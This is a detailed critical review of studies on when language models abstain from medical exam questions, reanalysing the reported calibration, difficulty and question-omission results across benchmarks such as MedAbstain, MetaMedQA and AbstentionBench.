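Avnat and colleagues found no significant correlation between how often a model answered and how accurate its answers were (0.12 for Claude and 0.43 for GPT-4). They take this as evidence against the theory that a model's confidence reflects its expertise.

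This conclusion is too strong, because the correlation compares categories of disorder, such as cancers and heart disease, rather than single questions. A model could abstain on exactly the right questions within each category and still show no correlation across categories. The reported p-values also imply that there were only about 14 categories. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.54 to be significant, so GPT-4's correlation of 0.43 is inconclusive.

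The accuracy figures cover only the questions a model answered. If a model abstains often in a category where it knows little, and abstains on the questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy in that category will rise. Good abstention therefore weakens the correlation between abstention and low accuracy that was supposed to reveal it.

The published totals allow a rough comparison of the questions Claude answered with those it skipped. GPT-4 correctly answered 59.5% of the 13,867 numerical questions that both models attempted, and 51.5% of the 7,348 that it attempted but Claude skipped. So Claude tended to abstain on questions that were somewhat harder, at least for GPT-4. The two models' abstentions also overlapped, with Claude abstaining on 82% of the numerical questions GPT-4 skipped, compared with 36% of all numerical questions.

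These abstentions were not random, but the overlap doesn't show that either model abstained because it was uncertain. Both may have reacted to the same type of question, such as one that asks for an unfamiliar statistic.

Avnat and colleagues also gave 100 numerical questions to two physicians and four medical students. When they could abstain, the six participants got 82.3% of their answers right. Their accuracy fell to 78.2% when they had to guess on the questions they had skipped. Claude's accuracy was 64.3% with the option to abstain and 59.3% without it. Abstaining seems to have helped Claude about as much as it helped the humans, although the difference for Claude was not statistically significant.

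#### MetaMedQA

MetaMedQA, a benchmark from Griot and colleagues (2025), includes medical questions with no correct option and others that nobody could answer. Work with the benchmark led to the claim that language models lack the metacognition, or ability to judge their own knowledge, needed for reliable medical reasoning. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) tested that claim on two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.5. The models answered 1,373 MetaMedQA questions, giving a confidence score with each answer and indicating whether they needed more information.

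| Measure | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| Recall on questions with no correct option | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Recall on unanswerable questions | 25.9% | 56.2% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If each model had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence, GPT-4.1-nano would have scored 0.246 and GPT-5.5 would have scored 0.128. GPT-4.1-nano's actual score was worse than this baseline, and GPT-5.5's was modestly better.

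GPT-5.5 did so much better that the general claim that language models lack metacognition no longer holds. But it still missed 44% of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was high. The recall figures also don't show that uncertainty caused the abstentions, because a model could recognise a flawed question by its wording. A more direct test would compare a model's confidence on the flawed questions it caught with that on the ones it missed.

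### Changing a model's confidence

A correlation between confidence and abstention could arise because something else influences both. Kumaran and colleagues therefore changed the confidence of Gemma 3 27B directly and watched what happened to its abstentions. Their method, activation steering, alters the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text:

1. They ran Gemma on questions with an abstention option and recorded its internal numbers just before it answered.
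2. They selected 25 correct answers with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and subtracted the average numbers of the low group from those of the high group. The result is a "direction" that represents higher confidence.
3. On 500 other questions, they added a small multiple of this direction to Gemma's internal numbers, or subtracted it, and let the model answer.

Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the questions when pushed most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. The questions and the model's stored knowledge were the same in both cases, so the intervention must have caused the difference.

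It is less certain that the researchers were changing how sure Gemma was of its answer. They had selected the two groups of cases by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. These probabilities averaged 64% and 12% in the high group, and 29% and 27% in the low group. The direction therefore also separates cases where Gemma was close to abstaining from cases where it was not. Pushing along it could change the abstention rate even if the direction had little to do with confidence in the answer.

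Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving between the abstention option and the real answers, and 26% to a change in Gemma's confidence threshold for answering. But the first measure includes the probability of abstaining, which largely determines whether the model abstains, so it was bound to explain much of the effect. They built the direction from questions with an abstention option to match the setting in which they used it. Building it from questions without the option would have tested more cleanly whether confidence itself drives abstention.

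The steering also did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. As the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, the accuracy of its answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, and about half of the additional answers were correct.

### Warnings and stated thresholds

Researchers can change what a model is told about the consequences of errors instead of changing its confidence. Kalai and colleagues did this using points and found that GPT-5 and Grok 4 scored better when the question stated a penalty, but still answered too often when the penalty was high.

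Madhusudhan and colleagues described the cost in words instead. Their standard prompt simply included the option "I Don't Know/None of the above", and a second prompt added a warning about the consequences of wrong answers. One of their tests has 900 questions about Carnatic music, the classical music of southern India, and half of these have no correct option. Since the two halves are equal in size, the published rates also reveal how often each model abstained on the answerable questions:

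| Model | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Abstention on answerable questions | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.8% → 50.8% | 7.8% → 17.2% | 0.97 → 0.97 |
| GPT-4 32K | 22.8% → 44.8% | 2.8% → 13.4% | 1.17 → 0.98 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 27.3% → 65.1% | 12.1% → 40.9% | 0.57 → 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5% → 35.5% | 1.3% → 26.5% | 0.41 → 0.26 |

The first figure in each cell is for the standard prompt and the second is for the prompt with the warning. The last column uses a measure from psychology that separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their willingness to say yes. If z is the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, then

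d′ = z(abstention rate on unanswerable questions) − z(abstention rate on answerable questions).

A sensitivity of 0 means that the model abstains equally often on both kinds of question. The warning made all four models abstain more often, but none became much better at abstaining on the right questions. GPT-4 Turbo's sensitivity didn't change.

Abstaining more often can be useful where wrong answers are harmful, but a higher abstention rate is not evidence that the model has become better at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

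Kumaran and colleagues gave the models a more precise instruction, to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Whether the models abstained depended on both the threshold and the confidence they had shown in the first round, as expected if they were following the instruction.

How often Gemma abstained depended heavily on the exact wording of the instruction. With the original instruction, it abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of these made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of the questions, and one made it abstain on all of them. The researchers used that one for the main experiment, so the result shows what Gemma can do with a favourable prompt rather than what it usually does.

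### Reasoning and training

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that models that think for longer notice less often that they can't answer. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but the dog's weight isn't given.

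One study compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were made from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention recall was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It was lower even on mathematics and science questions, although reasoning training had made s1.1 more accurate on the answerable ones.

The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer anyway. Sometimes they made up the missing information. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy but not its abstention. On one set of mathematics problems, abstention got worse.

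The likely cause is how developers train models to reason. Kirichenko and colleagues examined Tülu 3, a set of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Training on example replies and human preferences mostly increased abstention, but the last stage, which rewards answers that a program confirms are correct, reduced it. Such rewards favour a definite answer, as do the accuracy benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

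The most worrying exception for medicine is that abstention on questions with missing context dropped sharply during the first stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training examples may have included too few such questions. Incomplete patient histories pose the same type of problem, and abstention recall was close to zero on MediQ, the medical dataset in the benchmark.

The benchmark has some limitations. It uses a small language model to identify abstentions, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier. The results also concern flawed questions, so they show whether a model recognises a flaw, not whether it abstains when its confidence is low.

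Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step is different from training it to reason, which may be why such prompts have had mixed results. Madhusudhan and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting improved abstention. Machcha and colleagues found in MedAbstain that it typically had almost no effect, but their step-by-step prompt contradicted itself, so it was a poor test of the method.

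One model changed much more than this typical effect suggests. On MedQA, the step-by-step prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate from 38.2% to 60.0%. If abstentions account for all the changes in its answers, the model became no more selective, with an abstention precision of about 57% under either prompt.

### Examples and model size

Machcha and colleagues also report that adding worked examples to the prompt has a negligible effect on abstention, which is true of the median but misleading for many of the models. On the original MedQA questions, where the examples never had abstention as the correct answer, nearly all the Qwen models abstained less when given examples.

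For the altered questions, the researchers changed the examples so that abstention was correct in about a quarter of them. With these examples and no step-by-step prompt, the MedQA abstention rate rose in 11 of the 17 open models and fell in the other six:

| Model | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.9% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.4% | 30.1% |
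| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Phi-4 | 3.3% | 8.7% |

The 17 abstention rates ranged from 0.3% to 48.9% without examples and from 1.0% to 30.1% with four examples. The range may have narrowed because the models picked up from the examples roughly how often they were supposed to abstain, since four examples are unlikely to have taught them much medicine.

The MedAbstain results for "thinking mode", in which a Qwen model reasons before it answers, are less trustworthy. Machcha and colleagues report that thinking mode slightly reduces abstention. But on the original AMBOSS questions, the published thinking-mode rate for each of ten models equals either the model's ordinary rate with worked examples or the midpoint between its ordinary rates with and without them. For Qwen3-14B, the ordinary rates were 23.7% without examples and 2.6% with them, and the rate listed for thinking mode is the midpoint,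 13.1%.

Ten such matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Five of the ten involve Qwen2.5 models, which have no thinking mode. The reported drop in abstention probably comes from the worked examples, so these figures provide little evidence about reasoning.

Model size has no consistent effect either. On MedQA, the abstention rate in the Qwen2.5 family rose with size up to 7 billion parameters and then fell. In the Qwen3 family, it fell with size up to 8 billion and then rose. When the models could not abstain, accuracy generally improved with size in both families, apart from a dip in the largest Qwen3 model.

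Similarly, Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no difference in average recall on AbstentionBench between Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. GPT-5.5's large lead over GPT-4.1-nano on MetaMedQA doesn't contradict this, because the two models differ in age and training as well as in size.

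## How abstention changes with question difficulty

A model that recognises the limits of its knowledge should abstain more often on harder questions, provided they are also harder for the model. Machcha and colleagues tested this in a November 2025 workshop study, using the five difficulty levels of AMBOSS. Those levels reflect how well people answer the questions, which only loosely predicts how well models do.

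### What makes a question difficult

The most common measure of difficulty is the share of people who get a question wrong. *The role of artificial intelligence in medical education*, which tests models on the Turkish entrance exam for specialist training, uses fixed cut-offs that run from level 1, for questions at least 80% of candidates answered correctly, to level 5, for questions fewer than 20% did.

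Researchers can also measure difficulty by the models' own error rate. *Performance and reliability of large language models* does this for a European hand surgery exam, grading each item by how the tested models performed on it as a group. This ensures that the hard items are hard for models, but it also makes the finding that models do worse on them true by definition.

Another measure of difficulty is the number of reasoning steps a question requires. If a question describes a patient and asks for the right drug, the model has to work out the disease first. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get two steps right 81% of the time, and four steps 66%. Its confidence in the final answer may not reflect this drop in accuracy, because a model that has settled on the wrong disease can still be nearly certain which drug treats it.

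Finally, researchers can ask experts how hard a question is, but experts often disagree. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians rated 200 questions as easy, medium or hard. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement on difficulty was only 0.21, compared with 0.60 on whether a given answer was correct. When experts disagree about the answer itself, abstaining may be right no matter how much a model knows, although exam writers try to remove such questions.

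### The five AMBOSS levels

The five AMBOSS difficulty levels rank questions by how often users answer them correctly. The levels differ in size, but Machcha and colleagues drew 200 questions from each.

| Level | Label | Share of all AMBOSS questions | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very easy | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | Easy | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | Intermediate | 30% | 20% |
| 4 | Difficult | 15% | 20% |
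| 5 | Very difficult | 5% | 20% |

The AMBOSS levels are relative, unlike those for the Turkish exam. A question that 75% of people get right is always at level 2 in the Turkish scheme, but it could be at level 4 on AMBOSS if users do better on most other questions.

Sampling the same number of questions from each level makes the levels easier to compare, but it gives the hardest questions four times their normal weight. If a model abstained on 25% of level 5 questions and 5% of the others, its abstention rate would be 9% in the sample and 6% over the whole question bank. Level 5 may also contain a larger share of badly written questions than the other levels, because a confusing question gets many wrong answers whatever its subject.

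### Hard for students, easy for models

A question that is hard for students can be easy for a model. For example, many students will have learned in one lecture, and then forgotten, that homogentisate dioxygenase is the enzyme missing in alkaptonuria, a rare inherited disease that turns urine dark. A model's training text probably contains this fact many times, so the model can answer with good reason to be confident. A question that is easy for students can also be hard for a model, as with the question about brain bleeding in a patient born without a brain.

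Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, measured this mismatch on 667 retired questions from the US licensing exam, each of which more than 300 medical students had answered. They treated 21 language models as if they were exam candidates and fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each candidate an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, so that

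P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A question's difficulty is the ability level at which a candidate has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Difficulty for models and difficulty for students had a rank correlation of only 0.13. Of the third of questions that students found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models.

The second figure may be too high, because some of the models did suspiciously well. Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, got 71% of the questions right, not far behind the much newer o4-mini at 78%. Llama-3.1-8B got 89%, compared with 71% on MedQA in MedAbstain, although both question sets come from the same exam or its practice papers.

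Other exams show a closer link between difficulty and accuracy. Diniz, Yokoe and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams*, tested models on 702 questions at five difficulty levels. OpenAI's o3 got about 98% right at level 1 and 86% at level 5, so its error rate was roughly seven times as high on the hardest questions. When models answered incorrectly, 61% of the time they chose the same wrong answer that human users chose most often.

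Diniz and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.33 between a model's correctness and the share of users who were right. The correlation was lowest for o3, and they suggest that its advantage lies in the questions people find hardest. But o3 is right 94% of the time, which limits its correlation to about 0.42. GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.33, with a maximum of about 0.80. Relative to these maximums, o3's mistakes matched the questions people found hard more closely than GPT-4's did.

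In *Evaluating Source-Based Large Language Models for Preclinical Dermatology Education*, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on AMBOSS questions fell steadily with difficulty, from 7 out of 7 at level 1 to 92%, 85% and 73% at levels 2, 3 and 4. It got both level 5 questions wrong, as did the other three systems tested. Newer models decline less. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, which uses the Japanese national exam, three of the four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored above 90% even on the questions students found difficult.

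The AMBOSS levels only roughly separate easier questions from harder ones for the older and smaller models that Machcha and colleagues tested. A strong model could reasonably abstain at a similar rate at every level.

### The workshop study

For each level, Machcha and colleagues computed the rank correlations of conformal set size with abstention and with accuracy. If set size measures uncertainty and models abstain more when uncertainty is high, set size should correlate positively with abstention and negatively with accuracy.

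| Condition | APS set size and abstention | LAC set size and abstention |
|---|---|---|
| No step-by-step prompt | Positive, stronger on harder questions | Positive, weaker on harder questions |
| Step-by-step prompt | Positive, weaker on harder questions | Slightly negative at levels 1 and 2, zero at 3, slightly positive at 4 and 5 |
| Worked examples | Positive, with small and irregular changes | Positive without the step-by-step prompt, zero or negative on easy questions with it |
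| Altered questions | Positive, stronger on harder questions | More positive than on unaltered questions, mainly without the step-by-step prompt |

The abstract describes a positive link between uncertainty and abstention that is "amplified under higher difficulty". The table supports this for APS without the step-by-step prompt and for LAC with it. In the other two combinations, the link weakens as questions get harder. APS and LAC start from the same probabilities, so a result that changes direction between them is weak evidence for a general claim about uncertainty.

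Larger prediction sets went with lower accuracy at every difficulty level, for both scores. With APS, this link grew stronger on harder questions without the step-by-step prompt and weaker with it. Worked examples strengthened the link for both scores. The link is less informative if accuracy was calculated as in MedAbstain, where an abstention counts as an error, because any tendency to abstain when the set is large would automatically lower accuracy for large sets.

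Machcha and colleagues suggest that the link between APS set size and abstention weakens on harder questions under the step-by-step prompt because writing out reasons encourages a model to commit to an answer. This would fit Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning training makes models abstain less. However, the models in the workshop study had to output a single answer token in every condition, so it is unclear how much they reasoned. APS is also limited here because its sets often contained most of the options on altered questions with an abstention option, and the size of a nearly full set mainly reflects how many options the question has.

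### A rising correlation with a flat rate

The conclusion of the workshop study seems to contradict its abstract. There, Machcha and colleagues write that greater difficulty "does not materially change aggregate uncertainty or abstention". In the appendix, they mention a slight but inconsistent rise in abstention.

Both statements can be true, because changing which questions a model abstains on, but not how many, can change the correlation without changing the abstention rate. In the invented example below, each group has 100 questions, half with two options in the conformal set and half with four, so the average set size is three in every group.

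| Group | Abstentions with small sets | Abstentions with large sets | Abstention rate | Correlation of set size and abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 9 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 20% | 0.05 |
| Hard questions, better chosen | 2 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 20% | 0.40 |
| Hard questions, more abstention | 19 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 40% | 0.04 |

From the first row to the second, the correlation rises from 0.05 to 0.40, while the average uncertainty and the abstention rate stay the same. The model abstains no more often on hard questions than on easy ones, but it is better at choosing which hard questions to abstain on. In the third row, it abstains twice as often but chooses no better than it does on easy questions.

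A model that makes more mistakes on harder questions has to abstain more often on them to keep its error rate down, even if it is good at choosing which questions to abstain on. GPT-4o mini got 8% of the level 2 dermatology questions wrong and 27% of those at level 4. If it had abstained on 10% of the questions at each level, it could in principle have avoided every mistake at level 2. At level 4, abstaining only on questions it would have got wrong would have avoided just 10 of every 27 mistakes, an abstention recall of 37%.

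A flat average set size could also be a warning sign, because it would appear if the models were as confident on hard questions as on easy ones but got more of the hard ones wrong. The conformal guarantee applies only to the average over all questions, so it wouldn't prevent this. For example, the sets could contain the correct answer 97% of the time at level 1 and 80% at level 5.

#### Missing results

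The workshop study shows the correlations only in a bar chart, without the numbers. It does not report how often models abstained, how accurate they were, or how often the sets contained the right answer at each difficulty level. These figures would show whether models become more overconfident on harder questions despite the flat average.

The study also leaves out confidence intervals and does not specify whether each correlation compares questions or models. If it compares the 24 models listed, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the differences between levels could easily be chance. If it compares questions within one model, each level has about 140 test questions and the interval narrows to between 0.14 and 0.44.

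But many models abstained too rarely to compare questions. In the MedAbstain results, Llama-3.2-1B abstained on about four of the 700 unaltered AMBOSS questions, which is fewer than one per difficulty level. The GPT models have no recorded abstentions, so a correlation can't be calculated for them. Pooling the answers of all models would provide enough abstentions, but the Qwen models abstain much more than the rest, so a difference between model families could be mistaken for a response to uncertainty.

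Machcha and colleagues recommend adding error–coverage curves for each level, which would show how well set size identifies errors. If keeping the 80% of answers with the smallest sets halved errors at level 1 but barely reduced them at level 5, set size would be a poor guide where it is needed most. Because set sizes are whole numbers, each curve would have only a handful of points. Curves based on the option probabilities would have more.

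### Physicians and models as graders

Philipp and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of abstention by humans and models across levels of difficulty, although the task was grading answers, not giving them. Ten physicians and nine language models graded five answers to each of 3,800 questions from German medical flashcards. They marked each answer "correct" or "incorrect", or chose "abstain" if they lacked the expertise to judge. All graders could see a reference answer. The table shows abstention rates for the physicians and five of the models, with questions grouped by the physicians' average difficulty rating.

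| Grader | Easiest | Second | Third | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.7% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.9% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 7.5% |

The physicians abstained five times as often on the hardest questions as on the easiest. Some of that increase comes from how difficulty was measured, since a physician who doesn't know enough to grade an answer will probably also rate the question as hard. Abstention rates also varied widely between physicians. On the hardest questions, the middle half of physicians abstained 7% to 41% of the time.

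Only GPT-5 Nano shows a clear rise in abstention as questions get harder, and that rise is based on 11 abstentions. Each question had five answers to grade, so those 11 could come from as few as three questions. The two models that abstained most often, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, were also the two worst graders.

Gemini 3 Flash never abstained in 19,000 gradings. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians graded, it agreed with their consensus 88% of the time, about as often as a single physician agreed with the other nine. But it didn't flag any of the 12% of grades that differed from the consensus. Philipp and colleagues don't report how the models' grading accuracy changed with difficulty, so the right amount of abstention on the hardest questions is unknown. They also told the models to act as medical experts and used the lowest available reasoning settings, both of which may have discouraged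 abstention.

### Confidence on harder questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) examines this effect in eleven language models. It notes that the simplest explanation for the effect in people is statistical, since confidence is a noisy measure of accuracy and so varies less than accuracy does. If o3 had stated its average accuracy of 93.6% as its confidence on every orthopaedic question, it would have been underconfident by about 4 percentage points at difficulty level 1 and overconfident by about 8 at level 5.

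The o3 model was mostly underconfident. It was wrong on only 6% of questions. If it was about as accurate on the 400 questions used to measure calibration, overconfidence accounts for at most 6 points of its 18-point calibration error, and underconfidence for at least 12. A rule that withheld its low-confidence answers could have discarded many correct ones.

The calibration study by Boie and colleagues did not assess question difficulty, so the overconfidence it found in social and preventive medicine could be due to harder questions rather than the subject.

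Discrimination matters more for abstention than calibration does, and *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) suggests that it breaks down on the hardest questions. The paper concerns systems that look up documents when their confidence is low, which is much the same decision as whether to abstain. Its main results compare three sets of medical questions:

| Question set | Accuracy | AUROC of confidence |
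|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro Medical | 80.8% | 0.891 |
| MedQA | 72.2% | 0.781 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 0.506 |

On MedXpertQA, the confidence score did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Guessing explains more of this result than the paper allows. The paper argues that low accuracy is not enough to explain it, because 14.8% is well above the 10% expected from guessing. Suppose, however, that the model could reliably answer some questions and guessed at random on the rest. An accuracy of 14.8% would then mean that it answered about 5% of the questions reliably and guessed another 9.5% correctly. Nearly two thirds of its right answers would be lucky guesses, which no confidence score can separate from unlucky ones. Even a score that perfectly identified the reliable answers would have an AUROC of only 0.68.

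The low AUROC of the more capable Qwen3.7-Plus is harder to explain. The model answered 57.5% of the MedXpertQA questions correctly, so by the same calculation it could have reached an AUROC of 0.96. It reached 0.61, the highest of the five models tested. Withholding its least confident answers would remove only slightly more errors than withholding the same number at random.

#### Difficulty for people as a cue

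A model might also abstain because a question looks hard, whether or not it is unsure of the answer. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) compared models' uncertainty with their judgments of difficulty on questions from the US licensing exam and a certification exam for physician assistants. They measured uncertainty from the probabilities each model gave the answer options, and separately asked models which of two questions examinees would find harder.

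The best uncertainty measure correlated with real difficulty at 0.33 on the first exam and 0.39 on the second. The best judge, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.42 and 0.44 by comparing questions. These figures come from the best of 13 models for the uncertainty measure and the best of six for the comparisons, so typical results would be lower. *Performance of Plug-In Augmented ChatGPT*, a German board exam study, found no significant correlation between ChatGPT's confidence and difficulty for humans.

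A model's estimate of how hard a question is for students is little help in deciding when the model should abstain. Li and colleagues showed models each question with its correct answer, asked them to rate its difficulty for students, and checked whether the ratings predicted the models' own mistakes. On the medical questions, the average AUROC was 0.55, and GPT-5's was 0.60.

Surface features would not help much either. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) examined what distinguishes the 894 questions marked as hard in the MedAgentsBench benchmark. Within any one source, the hard questions looked like the rest, with similar question types and only slightly fewer diagnosis questions, even though their median length across all sources was 61 words, compared with 27 for the others.

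## Removing, adding or rewording information in the question

Questions at different difficulty levels also differ in subject, length and wording, so difficulty may not be the reason a model abstains more often at one level than another. A tester can avoid this problem by asking the same question twice, once as written and once with a deliberate change. The tester then knows what changed and how a reliable model's abstentions should change, if at all.

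### How a reliable model should respond

In the chlamydia case, the main kinds of change would look like this:

| Change | Example | Reliable response | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an essential fact | Leave out the sexual history and urine results | Recognise that the cause is unclear | Rises |
| Delete a trivial fact | Leave out that he met his partner on a trip | Same answer | Stays the same |
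| Reword faithfully | "It burns when he pees" for "pain on urinating" | Same answer | Stays the same |
| Add an irrelevant fact | His sister has hay fever | Ignore it | Stays the same |
| Add an invented finding | A high level of a blood marker that doesn't exist | Ignore it or point it out | Stays the same |

Omissions and additions call for different responses, so it makes sense to test them separately. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) does this with MedQA questions, adding outside claims in one test and removing clinical details in another.

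A false detail belongs in the last row only if the model could identify it as false. If the tester changes the urine culture so that it grows *E. coli*, a common cause of bladder infections, the model has no grounds for rejecting the result and should accept it. The tester has then written a new question with a different answer.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses a checklist for faithfully rewriting medical questions and answers in another style, such as a patient's or a textbook's. The rewrite must keep the medical meaning and add no facts or hedges such as "I'm not sure". The rule against hedges is especially important for testing abstention, because a hedge could prompt the model to abstain even though the medical facts are the same.

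The original questions are an imperfect baseline. For *Medmarks* (2026), a practising physician reviewed samples from four medical question sets, including MedQA and MedMCQA, and found many questions that nobody could answer as written. One asks what "blockers" are indicated for, without naming the kind of blocker. Another asks for the concentration of tropicamide, which has no single value. A model is right to abstain on such questions, even though the tester hasn't changed them.

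### How MedAbstain deletes a fact

Machcha and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, alter every question in three steps:

1. List the key facts in the question.
2. Pick the fact whose absence would make it hardest to reach the known correct answer.
3. Rewrite the question with only that fact removed.

The options and the answer key stayed the same, so a model still gets credit for guessing the original answer and none for abstaining.

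MedAbstain's changes are simple omissions, although the paper calls them adversarial. Every model received the same altered questions, and nobody searched for changes that would make a particular model fail. Such a search is far more damaging. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), automated attacks overturned a median of 94% of the answers that models had initially got right. MedAbstain's omissions are closer to ordinary practice, since patients seldom mention everything relevant in one conversation.

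The design has no control for rewording. GPT-4.1-mini may have changed other words while removing the fact, and some models change their answers when only the wording changes. Two more versions of each question, one rewritten with nothing removed and one with an unimportant fact removed, would separate these effects.

### Effects on accuracy and abstention

The table shows AMBOSS results for eight models tested without worked examples or a step-by-step prompt. The accuracy and set-size columns use the original questions with no abstention option as the baseline. The last column compares original and altered questions when the model could abstain. It omits the GPT models because their recorded rates of zero are doubtful.

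| Model | Accuracy after omission (%) | LAC growth from omission | LAC growth from the option | Abstention rate after omission (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.4 → 60.1 | +0.87 | +0.30 | – |
| GPT-4o | 66.6 → 51.9 | +0.69 | +0.56 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9 → 45.4 | +0.43 | +0.36 | blank → 2.9 |
| Phi-4 | 55.0 → 44.6 | +0.62 | +0.93 | 1.4 → 3.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.7 → 43.3 | +0.60 | +0.55 | 0.4 → 1.7 |
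| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.9 → 43.4 | +0.82 | +1.47 | 14.3 → 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.4 → 35.9 | +0.66 | +1.45 | 36.7 → 45.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 21.7 → 20.4 | +0.19 | +0.96 | 36.6 → 36.0 |

Removing information from the question lowered accuracy in all 43 comparisons across the two question sets, by a median of 8.3 points. Adding the abstention option lowered it by a median of 2.7 points. The weakest models lost little accuracy because they were already scoring close to chance.

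Machcha and colleagues' own tables contradict their claims that accuracy "remains stable or shows mild degradation" and that omission affects MedQA accuracy less than the abstention option does. Their charts may have misled them, because accuracy appears as a fraction next to set sizes counted in options. A 0.08 drop in accuracy looks negligible beside a 0.8 increase in set size.

Removing necessary information from the questions affected abstention much less than accuracy, and most of the models kept answering. On MedQA, the abstention rate rose in 14 of the 17 open models, but the median rise was only 2 percentage points, while the same models' accuracy without the option to abstain fell by a median of 7.7 points.

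Phi-4 is typical. When it was allowed to abstain on MedQA, removing information from the questions raised its abstentions from 1.3 to 3.3 per 100 questions and its wrong answers from 31.8 to 45.1. Qwen2.5-7B did much better. Its right answers fell by 13 per 100, but its abstentions rose by almost 11, so its wrong answers rose only from 23.7 to 26.1. This is roughly what a reliable model should do, although Qwen2.5-7B had also abstained on 38% of the intact questions.

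### Omission compared with the abstention option

Machcha and colleagues write in the MedAbstain abstract that an abstention option increases uncertainty and safer abstention "far more than input perturbations". For abstention, this is true by design, because they measured the effect of omission alone using questions without an abstention option, where the model could not abstain however uncertain it was. The fair comparison is between original and altered questions that both include the option, as in the last column of the table.

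In most models, adding an abstention option increased uncertainty more than omitting information from the question did. The reverse was true, as measured by the size of LAC prediction sets, in 5 of 22 models on AMBOSS and 6 of 21 on MedQA. These exceptions included GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on both datasets and the four most accurate models on MedQA. For GPT-4.1 on AMBOSS, omission enlarged the sets almost three times as much as the option did.

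These counts may still overstate the effect of the abstention option, because some of the growth in the sets may be only the extra label. After allowing for that label, omitting information certainly added more medical options to the average set than the abstention option did in 11 of the 43 comparisons. The abstention option certainly added more in only one, Qwen3-14B on MedQA (at least 0.50 against 0.49). The published averages don't show which added more in the other 31.

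APS gives the opposite result for GPT-4.1 on AMBOSS. Omitting information enlarged the prediction sets by 0.10, while adding the abstention option enlarged them by 0.91. But GPT-4.1's APS sets already included nearly every answer option, so omission could add little to them, whereas the abstention option raised the maximum set size by one.

The available evidence doesn't support the claim that omission matters far less. Omission lowers accuracy more in 34 of the 43 comparisons, and its smaller effect on set size is largely due to how labels are counted.

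### Did the altered questions warrant abstention?

GPT-4.1 still chose the original answer on 60% of the AMBOSS questions after the supposedly most informative clue was removed, so that clue can't always have been essential for picking an option.

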